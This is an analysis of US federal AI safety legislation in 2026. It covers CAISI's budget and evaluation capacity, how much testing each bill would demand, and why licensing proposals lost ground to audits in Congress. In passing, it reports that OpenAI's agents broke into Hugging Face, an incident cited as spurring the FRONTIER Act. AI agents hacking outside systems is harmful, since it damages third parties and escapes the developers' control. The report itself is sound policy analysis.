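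CAISI, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the federal body with the most relevant experience. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including the half of a $10 million loan that it is spending this year. The British institute has almost six times that amount and more than three times as many staff. The two funding comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

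Testing American frontier models is only part of CAISI's job. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists work on security guidelines, foreign AI systems and international standards. In March 2026 it took on helping federal agencies evaluate AI tools before using them, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Its recent published work includes evaluations of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in mid-June. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer, so outsiders can't judge how well it tests the newest American models.

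The center also lacks a permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring more money and attention. CAISI would benefit from more influence. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department acted against the model in June, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision.

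To compare the workloads in the different texts, suppose developers finish 30 covered models a year, a plausible number given Kumar and Manning's forecasts.

| Text | Who would test or review the models | Time for each model | Models under review at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Developers test, a new Commerce office may review | Up to 90 days | About 7 |
| AI Safety Board bill | A new board in the Commerce Department | At least 45 days | About 4 |
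| S. 5061 | NSA | At least 21 days | About 2 |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | No fixed period | Depends on the program |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Private assessors, which CAISI licenses | Continuing oversight of companies | Depends on the number of developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July bill | Private assessors, which the Under Secretary licenses | Reports on each company at least every six months | Depends on the number of developers |

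A good test could cost more than CAISI can spend on each model. If CAISI spent its entire $10 million on 30 models, it would have about $333,000 for each. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues worked roughly 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their time would cost about $450,000, before any spending on the laboratory or staff. The larger trial needed to detect a doubling in success would cost about $1.9 million in wages alone.

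Obernolte's H.R. 9363 would give CAISI $20 million a year, or about $667,000 for each of the 30 models. He thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, but a House rule on spending kept the bill at the lower figure. More money wouldn't immediately solve CAISI's staff shortage. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that the experts it needs can easily earn more at private companies. The June draft would let CAISI pay above the normal federal scale.

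OpenAI's June blueprint would depend on CAISI more than any of the bills would. Khan explains that CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block the release, and that a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI could finish only 15 of 30 evaluations on time, developers could release the other 15 models without a completed evaluation. A developer that expected a bad report might submit its model when CAISI was busiest.

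Most of the bills would give the testing to another office. The Energy Department and the NSA can handle classified tests, while CAISI leads unclassified ones. But a new testing office would have to hire from the same small group of experts, and it might weaken CAISI by taking its staff. Whichever office runs the tests could save money by holding one large uplift trial a year with several companies' models. Cheaper tests could then show whether a new model was much more capable than those in the trial, and officials could reserve the expensive studies for models that were.

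## How the proposals fared in Congress and with the public

Neither chamber of Congress has held a floor vote on a bill that would require approval before a model's release. Such rules lost their best-known backers between 2023 and 2025, and the bills with the broadest support now rely on audits and incident reports. AI incidents in the summer of 2026 and the November elections made a federal law more likely, but President Trump still opposes most regulation and can veto what Congress passes.

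### 2024: no sponsor, a veto and a late start

The Center for AI Policy released its permit statute on April 9, 2024. A LessWrong post about the release, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quotes a news report describing the draft as "so far without any congressional sponsors." Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so no committee could consider the text. The Center tried again in 2025 but then ran out of money.

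California's legislature got further that year with SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep a way to shut their models down. It didn't require a license, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. Sara Hooker had made much the same criticism of compute thresholds that summer. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it in 2025.

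Senator Romney's S. 5616 came too late in the 118th Congress to have much chance of passing, and it lapsed on January 3, 2025. The sponsors probably meant it as a starting point for the next Congress, but Romney, its main advocate, had not run for re-election and left the Senate the day the bill lapsed.

### 2025: Altman's reversal and a 99 to 1 vote

Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency in 2023. In May 2025, when Senator Cruz asked him how harmful a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be, Altman said it would be disastrous.

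The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because Cruz had asked about a bad version of the idea and Altman's proposal covered systems much more powerful than those of 2023. But OpenAI's models had improved greatly by 2026, and the company's blueprint that June still didn't require approval. Altman had given up the approval rule, at least for the models his company was selling.

Companies were also trying to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill that reached the Senate in 2025 included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senators voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina dissenting, according to Broadband Breakfast. The vote showed that almost no senator would block state laws without a federal law to replace them, though it didn't show that senators wanted that federal law to be strict.

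In December 2025 Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Companies wanted preemption of state laws badly enough that it became a bargaining tool, and a bill's sponsor could ask for audits and incident reports in return.

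### The FRONTIER Act and the Hugging Face attack

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan offered that trade in their June 2026 draft, which included a three-year freeze on state laws. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote on June 16 to oppose the freeze. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast.

The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The attack gave the sponsors a recent example of what they wanted companies to report, though it didn't lead to the bill. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a press release archived by Capitol Releases.

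Safety and consumer groups were divided over the bill. Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, supported it after the sponsors responded to its criticisms of the draft, according to Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less enthusiastic. Saxena reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

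### September: warnings from inside the industry

In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade." On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

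These statements weakened a standard argument that regulation would force American companies to move more slowly than they wanted. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said the next day that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

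House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that companies could slow down by themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, which makes a common rule more useful to the companies than Johnson allowed. His fear of losing the American lead to China would remain.

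### Why the Senate didn't act before the election

The Senate bill with the best prospects came from Majority Leader John Thune, who controlled the floor schedule, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar. They were revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in 2023 and a committee had approved in the previous Congress. The revision would impose a duty of care. Negotiators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would put some of the burden on developers without making them wait for approval.

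*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Five days later, Thune wondered aloud whether it would get "any traction". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wasn't part of the talks and opposed both a light-touch law and letting a weak federal standard preempt state laws. By September 29 the talks had stopped. According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

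Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. In a letter quoted by Solender, they wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that industry-led evaluations "are not enough." Hawley presented the bill to reporters as a modest step, saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it." That was a sensible way to approach Republicans who disliked new regulation, but the leaders didn't schedule a vote before the election.

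John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent on September 16 for a narrower bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Members of Congress were still asking for a kill-switch law in December.

Advocacy groups wanted more than Kennedy was offering. Also on September 16, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations asked senators for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that would leave stronger state laws in place. The signers included the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The 20 organizations called these measures a minimum and didn't include licensing. The Future of Life Institute also signed, although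 in 2024 it had recommended a license for distribution.

Senator Warner's AI Safety Board bill would have met some of these demands, but Cruz blocked it on September 29. Trump and six technology companies signed their voluntary accord the same day. Everett and Gold had reported early that morning that the Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz talks were at a standstill, so the signing can't explain why the talks failed. But opponents of legislation could now point to the accord as an alternative. The House had already begun a recess that would last until after the election.

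### The elections and the polls

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, so more states may pass AI laws while Congress negotiates.

The polls suggest that AI mattered to voters, but not which rules they wanted.

| Poll | Finding | What it leaves open |
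|---|---|---|
| Associated Press and the research center NORC, September 2026 | 64% of Americans think AI has been developing "too fast" | Whether the government should slow it, and how |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | More than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice | Whether they were thinking of AI safety or of data centers |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll, possibly the same one, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about a pandemic could both have given that answer. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, so local complaints probably account for a good part of the 56%. Neither the 64% nor the 56% is evidence that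 the public wants officials to approve each model.

Companies and their critics both spent heavily to influence candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. After the election, more than 50 groups asked Democratic leaders to deny committee chairs to members who take money from industry-backed PACs, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*.

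Some new members have already made detailed proposals. Scott Wiener, whose California bill Newsom vetoed, won a House seat and wants federal safety standards with independent verification. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan would go further and ban superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable AI.

### The rewrite of the FRONTIER Act

The election helps explain why Trahan proposed a stricter FRONTIER Act in November. In September, when Republicans controlled both chambers, she needed Obernolte's support and had to accept preemption that some Democrats and safety groups disliked. In the new House, Democrats can pass a bill without Republican votes.

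She may lose support elsewhere because of the rewrite. The original bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, but Obernolte hasn't joined the rewrite. Floor preemption also gives companies less of what they wanted in return for audits. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said the test for any federal law is "do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue that depends on an assumed rise in AI use.

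On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested a compromise in which Congress would match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to add their own rules. Companies might get something close to a single standard, though a much stricter one than they had asked for.

### Which committee should write the law?

Democrats also disagree about who should write AI legislation. Existing bills have gone to different committees, with S. 2938 referred to Senate Commerce and the AI Kill Switch Act to House Homeland Security. Representative Lieu had privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI, and in October Jeffries declined to rule one out. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against a select committee to protect their jurisdictions.

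In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee but lost the race for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer hasn't taken a public position on it.

A new committee could combine the competing bills and develop some expertise. But it would need members, staff and rules, and unless it had the power to send bills to the floor, the existing committees would still have to approve them. The existing committees could start work in January. Cantwell would normally take over the Senate Commerce Committee from Cruz, which could help the bills that Cruz opposed.

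Lieu will have more influence over the decision because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November 18. He wants to pass his kill-switch bill before the current Congress ends, Broadband Breakfast reports, and is drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose three leaders include his Republican cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran. The new caucus could help find Republican votes, though it can't approve bills itself.

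### Where the bills stood in early December

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 draft | No sponsor at its release |
| S. 5616 (Romney) | Lapsed on January 3, 2025 |
| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Referred to Senate Commerce, no floor vote |
| Great American AI Act | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, no floor vote, revision in progress |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In House Homeland Security |
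| S. 5061 (Warner) | Introduced in July, no floor vote |
| AI Safety Board bill | Blocked by Cruz on September 29 |
| Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz bill | Talks stalled in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September, no floor vote |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Announced |

The pending bills will lapse on January 3, 2027. Sponsors could avoid that by attaching their text to must-pass legislation, such as the annual defense bill. Members of both parties are trying to attach limits on chip exports to China this way, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Rules for frontier models have less support. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on the core ideas for a federal law or on whether it should displace state laws.

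The Democrats' majorities aren't large enough to pass a law alone if Republicans and the president resist. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, it will need four Republican votes in the Senate to reach the 60 required to end debate. If the president vetoes it and every member votes, an override would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House.

Given Hawley's record, four Republican senators seem within reach for a testing or audit bill. Eleven would be much harder to find, so a bill's prospects depend in practice on what Trump would sign. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to match their proposals to the White House's March framework, which included protecting children and holding down electricity costs. A bill could combine those aims with audits of frontier models. Trump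 seems unlikely to accept a rule requiring approval for every model, though his administration's treatment of Fable shows that he will restrict a model when his officials want to.

In early December, a new organization called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and has a budget of at least $1 million. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write a good law. But Congress would have to pass the pause first, which is harder than passing an audit bill. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress.

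### Did audits win on the merits?

Supporters of audits can argue that they persuaded people. By 2026, researchers had given good reasons to doubt that officials could judge a license application. The September coalition letter fits this explanation, since its demands did not include licensing, and even a group that had once recommended licensing signed it. But the letter listed only minimum demands, so some signers may still want licenses but think they can't get them.

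The opponents' statements fit that explanation less well. Johnson talked about China, Cruz about the power of a new board, and Trump about a hoax. None of these objections is about weak tests. Audits also depend on many of the same tests, so doubts about the tests should have hurt both approaches.

Industry influence also helps explain how the proposals fared. Altman's support for licensing faded as his company had more to lose from it. Large developers accept audits and disclosure in exchange for a national standard, and the FRONTIER Act of July offered roughly that bargain. But companies helped defeat SB 1047, which required audits and no license, so they didn't simply prefer audits to licensing. They seem to have accepted audits once states were passing laws anyway.

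The AI companies' influence has limits. They lost 99 to 1 in the Senate when they sought preemption of state AI laws and offered nothing in return, and Trump brushed off several of their leaders when they asked for a slower pace. The companies also disagree with one another, and Anthropic and the president of OpenAI have funded opposing political groups.

Donations may affect Democrats too, but the most striking evidence is weak. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that a program built by a member of Jeffries' staff produced a September memo that recommended hearings "rather than a bill" and mentioned Anthropic's donations to the party. Jeffries' office said he didn't know about the program and never used its material.

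Influence seems to explain the proposals' fate more than persuasion does, but the need for Republican votes may matter as much as either. Green-Lowe rewrote his model statute in 2025 to win Republican support. Hawley and Blumenthal replaced the license they proposed in 2023 with required testing. The Sanders-Casar bill brought approval rules back to Congress in September 2026, after alarming incidents rather than any breakthrough in testing.

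The new House is a partial test of these explanations, because Democrats there could pass an approval rule without Republican votes. If they choose audits anyway, the reason could still be that they want a bill that can pass the Senate. Their reasons would be clearer if they also rejected an approval rule in bills meant only to show what the party wants.
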